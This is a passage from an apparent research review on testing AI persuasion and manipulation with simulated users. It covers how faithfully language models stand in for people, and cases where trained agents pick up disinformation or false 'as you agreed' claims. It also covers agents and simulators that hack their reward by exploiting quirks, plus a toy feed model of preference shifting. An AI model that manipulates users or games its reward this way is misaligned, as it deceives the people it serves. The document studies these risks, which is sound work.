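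Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best compromise combined instructions about acceptable strategies, a few clean examples to learn from and a penalty for misaligned tactics. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and labelled the strategies, so any blind spot it has affects both the reward and the measurement.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found smaller effects with a different setup. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, choose between two versions of a message, and the model trains on the winning version. The messages are sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Disinformation in a Qwen model's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with one training method, although the prompts told the model to stay truthful. It fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in a Llama model's posts. Most other measures of harm rose,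 often by less than two percentage points.

### Persuadees not seen in training

Han and colleagues tested their persuaders on two persuadee models that they had not used in training. The table gives the average rise in agreement across three collections of topics, in points out of 100.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (training persuadee) | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
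| Same, trained without theory of mind | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Same, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Same, trained without theory of mind | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Same, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

The persuaders built on Llama improved against every persuadee. Those built on Qwen improved against Llama-3.1 but not against Phi-4. Against Phi-4, ToMAP did about as well as the untrained model, and ordinary training did worse. Some of what they learned was therefore probably specific to the persuadee they trained with. The Qwen version of ToMAP outperformed the untrained model by about 10 points against Qwen3-Next-80B and 6 against GPT-4o-mini, both larger persuadees.

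PROBE-RPO's persuader won full acceptance in 52% of 60 scenarios with its training persuadee, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It beat the untrained persuaders in the comparison with all three persuadees, so its success did not depend only on one model's quirks. But the written profiles behaved differently depending on which model played them. Persuadees whose position was tied to their identity accepted 80% of the time when played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 30% when played by Claude Haiku 4.5. They were the easiest type to persuade with GPT-5.6 Luna and the training persuadee, but the hardest with Claude Haiku 4.5.

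### Tests with people

Human experts read 100 of ToMAP's conversations and judged the persuadee's final attitude from the text. Their judgments matched the persuadee's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the ratings usually fit what the persuadee wrote, which makes the reward less arbitrary, but the experts were not being persuaded themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the agent can persuade people.

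El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by a Llama model before it was trained on simulated customers and one written after. People said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), significantly more than half. Deception can't explain much of this preference, because misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% of that model's pitches.

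*DiPS* (2026), the closest to a test of conversation, compares three agents that try to convince residents to evacuate, first with simulated residents and then with people. Overall acceptance was similar, but the results for particular characters sometimes reversed. In simulation, the two simpler agents easily convinced two characters, Bob and Mary, but when people played those characters, the paper's own agent did substantially better. The participants were playing characters and were in no danger themselves, so even this comparison is between two kinds of role-play. Testing whether simulated beliefs move as far as real ones would require people who state their own opinions.

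## How persuadable language-model users are compared with people

A persuader trained against a language model, as ToMAP was, learns which arguments persuade that model. Whether the same arguments would persuade people depends on persuasion fidelity, which is how closely an argument's effect on the simulated person matches its effect on the real one in frequency, size and direction.

A simulator can be faithful in one sense but not in another. In this invented example, four people rate a claim from 1 to 5, read an argument and rate the claim again. The table shows how much each rating changes.

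| | Anna | Ben | Cara | Dev | Average shift | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0.5 | |
| Simulator | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Program that never changes a rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The simulator gets the average effect exactly right. Its individual predictions are less accurate than simply assuming that nobody changes, because it predicts shifts for Anna and Ben, who did not change, and misses Dev's shift. It also gets the variation between people wrong, since it predicts two small shifts instead of one large one.

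How simulated users need to resemble people depends on the test. A tester comparing the overall success of two persuaders needs only the average effects. If the persuader picks arguments to suit each person, the tester needs individual predictions. Variation between users matters most in experiments like that of Williams and colleagues, whose assistant singled out 2% of its users, because an assistant can't single out a minority if all simulated users react alike.

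### Average effects

The best evidence for simulated persuadees concerns average effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of such a sample in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. According to the published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, GPT-4's training data end before many of the studies were published, so it can't have memorised all the answers.

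The correlation shows that the simulator ranks effects well, but not that it gets their size right. If every simulated effect were three times too large, the correlation would still be 0.85. Overestimation is a concern because Cui and colleagues (2025), who used language models to repeat experiments in psychology and management, found consistently larger effects than in people. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared models with people on a survey experiment about how accurate people think a claim is. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes of the effects and the conditions that strengthened or weakened them varied from model to model.

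Survey experiments also show everyone the same fixed material, while a trained persuader adapts over several turns. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It built simulated clients from people's descriptions of themselves, then had the same persuader model debate both the people and their simulated counterparts. The persuader got comparable scores with both. But a language model assigned those scores by judging the conversations, so they don't establish that people's opinions moved as far as the simulated clients' did.

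### Replies that changed someone's mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses records from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers took 2,262 posts and paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. They counted a reply as successful only if it earned the mark without further discussion. Eight models then played the poster and judged separately whether each reply had changed their view.

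The models were wrong in 41.1% to 46.1% of cases. Half of the replies had succeeded, so a coin toss would be wrong in 50%. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was highest for GPT-5.5 (0.178) and lowest for GPT-4o-mini (0.079).

The models made very different kinds of error. The table gives the share of replies that three of them accepted, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

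| Model and role | Replies that had changed the poster's view | Replies that had not | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the poster | 84% | 75% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 57% | 44% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 38% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 24% | 17% | 20% |

MiniMax-M2.5 accepts almost exactly as many replies as people did, but often not the same ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite appears twice because the researchers repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster had changed their view. With that prompt, Gemini accepted one reply in five instead of four in five, and all eight models became harder to persuade. A tester could therefore accidentally make a simulated user gullible or stubborn through the wording of the prompt.

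The strongest cues were the same for people and models, with both finding longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. They responded differently to finer cues. People were more likely to accept replies whose vocabulary differed from the post's, while models were less likely to. Confident wording helped persuade people but had no effect on models. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though there were only about 60 such replies.

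The models also agreed with one another much more than with people (kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55). This weakens tests of persuasive agents on persuadee models not seen in training, because success may reflect what the models have in common.

Noise in the labels probably explains some of the disagreement between the models and people. A poster may have ignored a good reply because an earlier one had already made the same point, or may have been persuaded later in the discussion, in which case the reply would still be labeled a failure. The models also knew nothing about the poster beyond the post. The kappa of 0.178 shows that the models are poor stand-ins for the poster, but not how far they fall short of a human guesser, because other people might not do much better at guessing which replies worked.

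### Simulated copies of 391 people

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave the models more information about the people they simulated. They recruited 430 people in the UK and analysed the answers of the 391 who completed the survey on time. For each of three topics (universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs), participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from −2 to 2, read three ChangeMyView comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models simulated each person on each topic, from a prompt with the person's initial rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores. This gave 1,173 simulated changes of opinion for each model, each matched to a real participant's response.

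With the real initial ratings, only Llama-3.3-70B of the six models showed a significant bias in either direction. The average error per person ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest bias, 0.01 points, because its errors in the two directions cancelled out, but its average error was 0.82.

When the models had to infer the initial ratings from the personal details, they got the distribution of opinions wrong, and all six then also gave significantly wrong final ratings. They therefore needed to be given the initial ratings, but doing well with them is less of an achievement than it may seem, because someone's opinion after reading three comments depends mostly on their opinion before. Many participants did not change their rating, and a program that repeated the initial rating would be exactly right about all of them.

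How the ratings changed is a better test of persuasion, and here the models did badly even with the right starting point:

- They changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by a single point. People more often stayed put, and moved further when they moved.
- Most of them chose the neutral rating too often and the extreme ratings too rarely.
- Their rankings of the comments were unrelated to those of the people they were simulating. The rank correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation.

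The third result matters most for training a persuader, because the persuader is rewarded for finding what convinces the simulated user.

Pohl and colleagues removed demographic details, personality scores or both from the prompts of three models, and the bias sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. This may be because these traits hardly mattered for the real participants either. Apart from one category of employment, none of them predicted how people's ratings changed. The finding might be different for topics closer to people's identity, which the researchers avoided because they wanted opinions that could change.

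A test for manipulation usually runs for more than one round. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round starts from the slightly wrong opinions the last one produced, so errors build up. They did not simulate several rounds, so it is unknown how fast the errors would build up.

### Seeing what other people think

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which people saw several conflicting opinions and chose whom to hear from next, as they often do on social media. The repeat used "digital twins", which were models given the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants. Each twin went through three rounds on either immigration or oil and fuel, giving 1,023 samples. In each round it rated a statement from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, rated the statement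 again, and chose whom to follow. The researchers tested 12 open models.

The twins had to supply their own initial opinions, unlike in the main experiment by Pohl and colleagues. The highest correlation between a model's initial ratings and those of the people it simulated was 0.31. For 10 of the 12 models, the overall distribution of ratings also differed significantly from the human one.

To measure conformity, the researchers correlated the change in a person's rating with the gap between their initial rating and the average of the other ratings they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for Llama-3.2-3B. The other model, Qwen3-4B, showed no conformity (−0.02).

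Twins from seven of the nine models that completed this stage had less of a preference than people did for following those who agreed with them. The distance between someone's own initial rating and the average rating of those they followed was 0.95 for people and larger for these twins. A simulator built on these models would understate how far users shut themselves off from opposing views. The average rating of the people a twin followed was highly correlated with the average for its human counterpart, but this measure is less informative. Both chose from the same list of candidates, so part of the correlation would appear even if the twins chose at random.

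### Where the errors come from

The most common explanation for simulated users who give way too easily is agreeableness learned from human ratings. Proma and colleagues link the twins' conformity to it, and Chen and colleagues suggest it is why models accept more replies when playing the poster than when observing. Pohl and colleagues suggest it may also explain the pull towards neutral ratings.

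None of the three studies showed that training on ratings causes the errors. In the one direct test, Pohl and colleagues compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive stages of its training as an assistant and found no general trend in how accurately they simulated people. Agreeableness can't fully explain the errors either, because three of the eight models that played posters rejected more replies than people did. It is also possible, though untested, that models treat any mention of changing their answer as a cue to change it.

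There is better evidence that describing a person to a model doesn't give it that person's opinions, since both studies that tried this failed. This may be because the model's own knowledge interferes. In the digital-twin study, two thirds of the statements were false, and models that reason before answering gave much lower initial ratings than people did (1.45 on average, against 2.25). Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising false statements. If so, a more capable model could be worse at simulating someone who holds a mistaken belief, which is the kind of user many tests for manipulation need.

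Simulated users have been shown to vary too little in some settings. In the UK study, the models ranked the same comments highly whichever person they were playing, while the participants disagreed with one another. In the digital-twin study, however, the reasoning models gave more varied initial ratings than people did, with many at the lowest end of the scale.

Wording has the most clearly proven causal effect, because the researchers changed nothing else in that comparison. Besides the switch from poster to observer, Pohl and colleagues showed half of the participants a statement in favour of each topic and the other half its opposite. On universal basic income, people's support fell by similar amounts in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's support fell by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour but by only 0.05 when it was against.

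Using a newer model doesn't reliably solve these problems. In the UK study, larger models in the same family usually made smaller errors, but Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, a lightweight model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The comments in the two ChangeMyView studies are public, so the models may have been trained on them and on people's reactions to them. Pohl and colleagues point out that this should make the models look more like people than they are.

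### Personas that become more extreme

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied radicalization, which nobody could ethically try on people. They built 3,309 personas from respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, and had Llama-3.1-8B play each one. A second copy of the model, the influencer, first found a belief that mattered to the persona. Over 30 turns, it tried to make the persona more extreme, either about that belief ("resonance") or about one the persona considered unimportant, such as that tea is more relaxing than coffee ("persuasion"). In the control conversations, the influencer discussed the belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would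 go to war for the belief or join a protest that might turn violent.

Both methods raised all six measures above the control, and resonance raised them more. Eight tactics, including flattery, criticism of opponents and unverified claims, all worked, but none was consistently best. The researchers got similar results with Qwen3-8B.

Seckin and colleagues reject the inference from their results that chatbots can radicalise people by building on what they already believe. They write that AI agents "are not models of humans" and that their study is about the agents' vulnerabilities. The three fidelity studies support their caution. The personas had traits from real respondents, but the model made up the beliefs that mattered to them, and models do badly at supplying a person's initial opinions. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model Seckin and colleagues used, was also among the more conformist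 digital twins, with a correlation of 0.50 against 0.32 for people.

The design also makes it hard to tell radicalisation from imitation. The instructions gave the influencer feelings of 100 out of 100 towards supporters and 0 towards opponents, and a willingness to give 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month. The control influencer's values were 50, 50, 0 hours and $0. The persona reports the same quantities in the questionnaire. If the influencer mentions them, or just conveys its enthusiasm, a persona that copies its partner will look radicalised.

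Seckin and colleagues considered a version of this problem and checked whether other beliefs changed too. A related belief did, while an unimportant one stayed comparatively stable. This rules out a persona that gives higher numbers to every question, but a persona that had picked up its partner's enthusiasm for a topic would probably also give higher numbers for a closely related belief.

The study shows that these two small models, when playing personas, give more extreme answers after talking to an extreme partner, and do so more readily about beliefs they have already expressed. This matters in its own right if people let personalised agents spend money or make decisions for them. The study measured willingness to go to war with a questionnaire, and the researchers found that the answers changed with the wording of the question.

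### Evidence that would carry a result to people

To apply such a result to people, researchers would first need to get real starting opinions by asking the people the personas represent what they believe and how strongly. They would then need to show those people some of the same messages and compare their changes in opinion with those of the simulated users, including how many change their minds and which messages persuade them. Researchers could do this for harmless beliefs. The messages should include some from the influencer being tested, because a simulator that reacts realistically to Reddit comments may react differently to messages that a model has optimised against it.

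People's responses can also help to build the simulator. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), researchers recorded people's beliefs throughout conversations with a persuader and found two patterns of change. Their simulated persuadee keeps an explicit record of its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that each message updates. Testers can therefore measure its beliefs directly, as in the recommender simulations. It scored 81 for resemblance to people, against 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary prompted language models. The score is promising, but it doesn't show that the simulator would react as people do to a persuader that is looking for its weaknesses.

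Another approach, proposed in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, is to keep people in the experiment and use the simulator to make the estimates more precise. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 simulated people move by 0.9 points on average after a conversation. The researchers also run the conversation with 200 real people, who move by 0.4 points, while the simulated versions of those 200 move by 0.8. The simulator overstates the effect by 0.4 points, so the corrected estimate for the larger group is 0.5. The correction works only if the 200 people are a random sample of the group, and its precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals.

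Neither method covers the outcomes that worry people most. Researchers could measure how a conversation changes someone's view of tea or even of basic income, but they couldn't responsibly try to make people willing to fight for a belief. Even if a simulator matched people on the milder questions, its results on willingness to fight would still be extrapolations.

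## Policies that exploit the simulator instead of a human weakness

Suppose a shopping assistant trained on simulated customers learns to start its replies with "As you agreed earlier" when the customer has agreed to nothing, and the share of simulated customers who buy rises from 20% to 60%. Two explanations would produce the same reward curve. The simulated customers may be reproducing a human weakness, people's reluctance to contradict themselves. Or the language model playing the customer may accept whatever the conversation says about the past, which few real customers would do. In that case the assistant has found a simulator artifact, meaning a regularity of the simulated user that real people lack.

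Checking beforehand that a simulator responds to persuasion as people do doesn't rule out exploitation. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it tends to lead the assistant to conversations in which the simulator errs in the assistant's favour, even if they are rare in ordinary use.

### Training against a predictable customer

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this problem user-simulator hacking in *LOGIGEN*. They train customer-service agents that look up and change records in a database while talking to a simulated customer. The reward depends on how close the database comes to the correct final state, which does not reward an agent for sounding convincing. However, an agent can still increase its reward by learning phrasings that make the simulated customer give extra hints or more convenient answers.

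To test for this, they trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, changing only the customer's temperature, which controls how random a language model's choice of words is. One customer had a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies almost deterministic, and the other had a temperature of 1.0. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the customer.

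The agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward in training than the agent trained at 1.0, and earned it sooner. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test customer, its scores stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1, its score on the retail tasks peaked at around training step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The scores of the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the other agent. A tester who used only the training simulator would have missed the drop and picked the worse agent.

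A low sampling temperature can turn a slight leaning in the simulator into a nearly reliable way to earn reward. In a simplified example, a simulated customer is about to answer "yes" or "no", and the agent finds a phrase that raises the simulator's probability of "yes" from 45% to 55%. At a temperature of 1.0, the phrase produces ten more "yes" answers per hundred customers. At 0.1, the simulator raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales, so the chance of a "yes" goes from 12% to 88%.

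The higher training reward at 0.1 is weak evidence of hacking, because a predictable customer is also easier to learn from. The falling score with GPT-4.1 is much better evidence. Zeng and colleagues infer the hacking from these curves and describe the exploited patterns only in general terms, so it is unclear what the agent learned to say. The experiment shows that some of the agent's skill was specific to DeepSeek-V3.2, but it doesn't show how either agent would do with people, because GPT-4.1 is also a language model.

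### Customers on "easy mode"

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with three people on each task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. They compared behaviour on four dimensions, and the table gives an example of each.

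| Dimension | Measure | People | A simulated customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

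When the agent pulls up the wrong reservation, a real customer may just write "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and suggested another way forward. Such differences make the agent's job easier, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an "easy mode". The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

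The simulated customers also gave higher ratings than people did. On a scale with three options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative 1.11 points higher. A system trained on such ratings could earn a high reward for conversations that people find robotic.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not fix this. In a trial on 50 tasks, researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

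The human side of the comparison has limits too. The participants lived in the United States and were acting out a customer's problem, so they may have been more patient or less invested than someone whose own flight was at stake. The measure of reactions to errors also counts matching phrases whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

Simulated users who are easier to deal with than real people can cause errors in both directions in a test of manipulation. A simulated customer who rarely objects may accept a false claim that most people would challenge, which makes a useless tactic look dangerous. But if the customer never gets impatient, a policy that delays a refund until people give up would gain nothing, and the test would miss a weakness that people do have.

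### Simulators that are harder to exploit

One remedy is to fit the simulator to better examples of user behaviour before training the assistant. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant, Gemma-3-4B, to edit documents and solve mathematics problems in conversation with a simulated user. The simulated user was Qwen2.5-7B, either unmodified or fine-tuned on recorded user turns ("aligned"). The editing score measures how much the final document overlaps with a target text.

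| Assistant | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Trained on fixed conversation logs | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Trained with the unmodified simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Trained with the aligned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the unmodified simulator made the assistant worse at editing than it was before. Wang and colleagues report that such simulators accept wrong work and give away the answer too early. The simulator can leak the answer because its prompt contains the reference solution, which a real user doesn't have. The reward in this experiment compares the final result with the reference, so a leaked answer raises it but flattery from the simulated user doesn't. The assistant is therefore more likely to exploit leaks than flattery.

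The same simulator still improved the assistant's mathematics, so an unrealistic user does not always do harm. Aligning the simulator added a further 2.2 points in mathematics, which is less than the variation between runs with the unmodified simulator. The experiment also provides little evidence about people, because the recorded user turns came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which also played the user in the final test. The result shows that training works better when the training user resembles the test user.

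Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how misleading a simulator can be. Let δ at each turn be the total difference between the simulated and the real probabilities of the user's possible replies, *R* the largest possible reward per turn and *H* the number of turns. For a given policy, the difference between its expected reward with real users and with simulated ones is at most

*R* × (*H*δ₀ + (*H* − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_{H−1})

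Errors in early turns matter more because they affect every later turn. If a simulator says "yes" 55% of the time where people say it 50% of the time, δ is 0.1, and the limit over seven turns is 28 × 0.1 = 2.8 times *R*. When the only reward is a final mark between 0 and 1, as in their training, the two averages can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so the limit is informative only when δ is below about 0.036.

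A more serious problem for tests of manipulation is that δ measures the simulator's errors only in the conversations that one policy would have with real people. Training changes the policy and therefore the conversations, so a simulator with a small δ for the original assistant may have a large one for the trained assistant.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat. Language-model judges then scored each assistant from 0 to 100 in conversations with various simulated users.

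| Who plays the user in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the prompted simulator | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

In the same study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. For the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, the figure was 58.1%. Training with the prompted simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points in tests with that simulator and by 12 in tests with the fine-tuned one, but produced no detectable improvement for people. Using a larger model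 as the prompted simulator didn't help either, though a larger fine-tuned one did.

This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that all four simulators fine-tuned to behave like users or people scored below the best general-purpose models. The tasks probably explain the difference. Fine-tuned simulators write like people but tend to lose track of detailed instructions, which matters more when rebooking a flight than when writing a blog post.

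Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to build a simulator, UserLM-2.0, with both qualities. They started with a model fine-tuned on real user messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying all of the user's requirements and for passing as a real user. The second reward came from a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones.

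Their simulator learned to exploit this discriminator, maximising its reward for naturalness within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, which real users don't do. The researchers solved this by retraining the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. A simulator could exploit any fixed standard of realism in the same way, including one used to certify it for a manipulation test.

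UserLM-2.0 produced a valid conversation for 46.2% of the test tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, the fine-tuned one from Suh and colleagues. A valid conversation covers at least 80% of the user's requirements, ends properly, passes basic quality checks and fools at least one of three discriminators. More than half of the conversations failed even though that last condition is lenient.

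The training also rewards UserLM-2.0 for sticking to its original goal to the end, whatever the assistant says. This helps test whether an assistant can complete a task. But people sometimes let an assistant talk them out of what they wanted, and a simulator rewarded for never giving up its goal would probably understate how often that happens.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

A tester who suspects that the shopping assistant's phrase is only an artifact of the simulator can start by having a model from another developer play the customer. If sales fall back to 20%, the phrase probably worked only on the original model, as with the *LOGIGEN* agent that did badly with GPT-4.1. But sales could also fall because the new model is harder to influence than people are, in which case the test would miss a real human weakness.

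If sales stay at 60%, the phrase does not depend on one model's quirks, but it may still exploit something that language models have in common. The same doubt applies to PROBE-RPO's success with new persuadees. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a prompted simulator, and it did much better than the untrained one with every simulated user they tried, but people did not prefer it. The same judges scored it each time, so some of the gain may be specific to those judges. A tester should therefore change the judge as well as the user. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement between simulators cannot replace a check with people.

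**Varying the randomness** is even easier, since it needs only the original simulator at a higher temperature or with reworded instructions. If the gain vanishes, the assistant was relying on replies more predictable than any real customer's. Some reduction is normal for any tactic, because a low temperature exaggerates small effects. If a clear gain remains, it comes from a stable tendency of the simulator, which could be a human tendency it has learned or a bias of its own, such as excessive agreeableness.

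A third approach is to test whether the policy can predict the simulator's verdict. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write plans for getting the best outcome under 72 simulated sets of rules, some based on real regulations with known loopholes. Another model, Gemini-3-flash, simulated the consequences of each plan. To check whether the policy had found loopholes in the rules or merely learned what Gemini-3-flash scores highly, the researchers had the policy predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It could not do so reliably, and they take this as evidence that its plans target the rules.

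That inference is reasonable but not strong. Training may teach a policy to exploit a habit of the simulator that the policy cannot report, much as the persuaders trained on Old Bailey trials often judged their own made-up claims to be true. A policy's ability to predict the verdicts is also ambiguous, because it may have learned the simulator's quirks or it may have learned what makes a good plan, which the simulator also recognises.

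Having people judge the same pairs would help show what the policy has learned. If its choices match the simulator's on pairs where people and the simulator disagree, it has learned the simulator's quirks, whereas matching people's choices means it has learned something more general. The test needs many of these disputed pairs, because random guessing on 400 of them would usually score between 45% and 55%.

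Liu and colleagues also had people check a sample of the simulator's translations of written plans into actions, and the checkers accepted 89.8% of them. This is good accuracy for ordinary plans, but the remaining tenth still matters because a policy in training could drift towards plans that the simulator misreads in the policy's favour.

The most direct test is to try the tactic on people. For the shopping assistant, researchers could recruit volunteers, give them a small budget to spend on harmless products, and randomly assign them to an assistant that uses the phrase or one that doesn't. Volunteers would consent to a study of sales techniques, and the researchers would explain the phrase afterwards and let them reverse any purchase. If the phrase raises sales, people are susceptible to it, at least when the stakes are low and the conversation is short.

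If the phrase makes no difference, it is probably an artifact, but the study may have been too small or the volunteers too wary. With 200 people in each group and sales of 20% in both, the results would still be compatible with a true rise of almost eight percentage points. A rise half that size would mean 40,000 extra sales among a million customers. To keep costs down, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain.

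Researchers cannot ethically run this test for the most worrying tactics, such as encouraging real gamblers to see whether they respond as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did. They could test a milder form, for instance whether people rate an assistant higher when it praises a harmless decision they already regret. A positive result would show that people reward this kind of approval, which would make it more plausible that real gamblers respond to encouragement in the same way. A negative result would be less informative, because someone with an addiction may want approval far more than a volunteer who regrets a minor purchase.

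## How far the findings depend on the assumed dynamics and mix of users

Even if a tactic that works on simulated users reflects a real human tendency, the test can mislead if its designers made that tendency stronger, faster or more common than it is in people. In their 2022 environment, Carroll and colleagues placed the region of highest engagement far from where most users started, and Chandra and colleagues had two facts in five point to the falsehood. Different choices might have led to different verdicts, which can only be checked by rerunning the tests with those choices.

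### One feed under different rules

A more general version of the earlier news feed shows how much can depend on a single number. At each step, the feed shows a story on topic A or topic B. An A story always earns 0.5 expected clicks. The first B story earns 0.2, and each one shown raises the expected clicks on the next by *d*, up to a maximum of 0.9. In this example, the reader would not endorse acquiring a taste for B.

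Over *H* steps, as long as B stays below its maximum, always showing B earns

0.2*H* + *d* × *H*(*H* − 1)/2

and always showing A earns 0.5*H*. The two are equal when

*H* = 1 + 0.6/*d*

and B earns more at any longer horizon. Mixing the topics does not help, because each B story makes the next one at least as valuable, so if B is worth starting it is worth continuing.

With *d* = 0.1 the break-even horizon is 7 steps, and with *d* = 0.02 it is 31. A tester using a horizon of 20 steps would therefore find an incentive to manipulate in the first simulator but not in the second, even though the reward and the learner are the same. Other details of the rule also affect the result.

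| Rule for topic B | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| Gains 0.1 per showing, maximum 0.9 | 7 |
| Gains 0.02 per showing, maximum 0.9 | 31 |
| Gains 0.1 per showing, maximum 0.6 | 10 |
| Gains 0.1 per showing, maximum 0.5 | None |
| Wears out, losing value with every showing | None |

The clicks that topic B earns could also rise at first and fall later. Suppose that *d* is 0.1 and that, from the eleventh showing onwards, each B story earns 0.1 less than the one before until B stories earn nothing. Always showing B then beats always showing A only at horizons from 8 to 19. But a policy that can switch topics can show B 13 times, move to A and stay 1.8 clicks ahead of always showing A at every longer horizon. A tester who compared only the two fixed policies would miss this and might conclude that long horizons are safe.

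Training may also fail to find an incentive that exists. With *d* = 0.02, B first earns as much as A on its sixteenth showing. A learner that picks topics at random for 40 steps shows B about 20 times, so only a handful of B stories do better than A, and only slightly. But always showing B would earn 3.4 more clicks over those 40 steps than always showing A. Mladenov and colleagues' learners had similar trouble with slow effects. A tester who reports that a policy did not change its users' preferences should therefore say whether the simulator rewarded changing them.

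### Mixing susceptible and immovable readers

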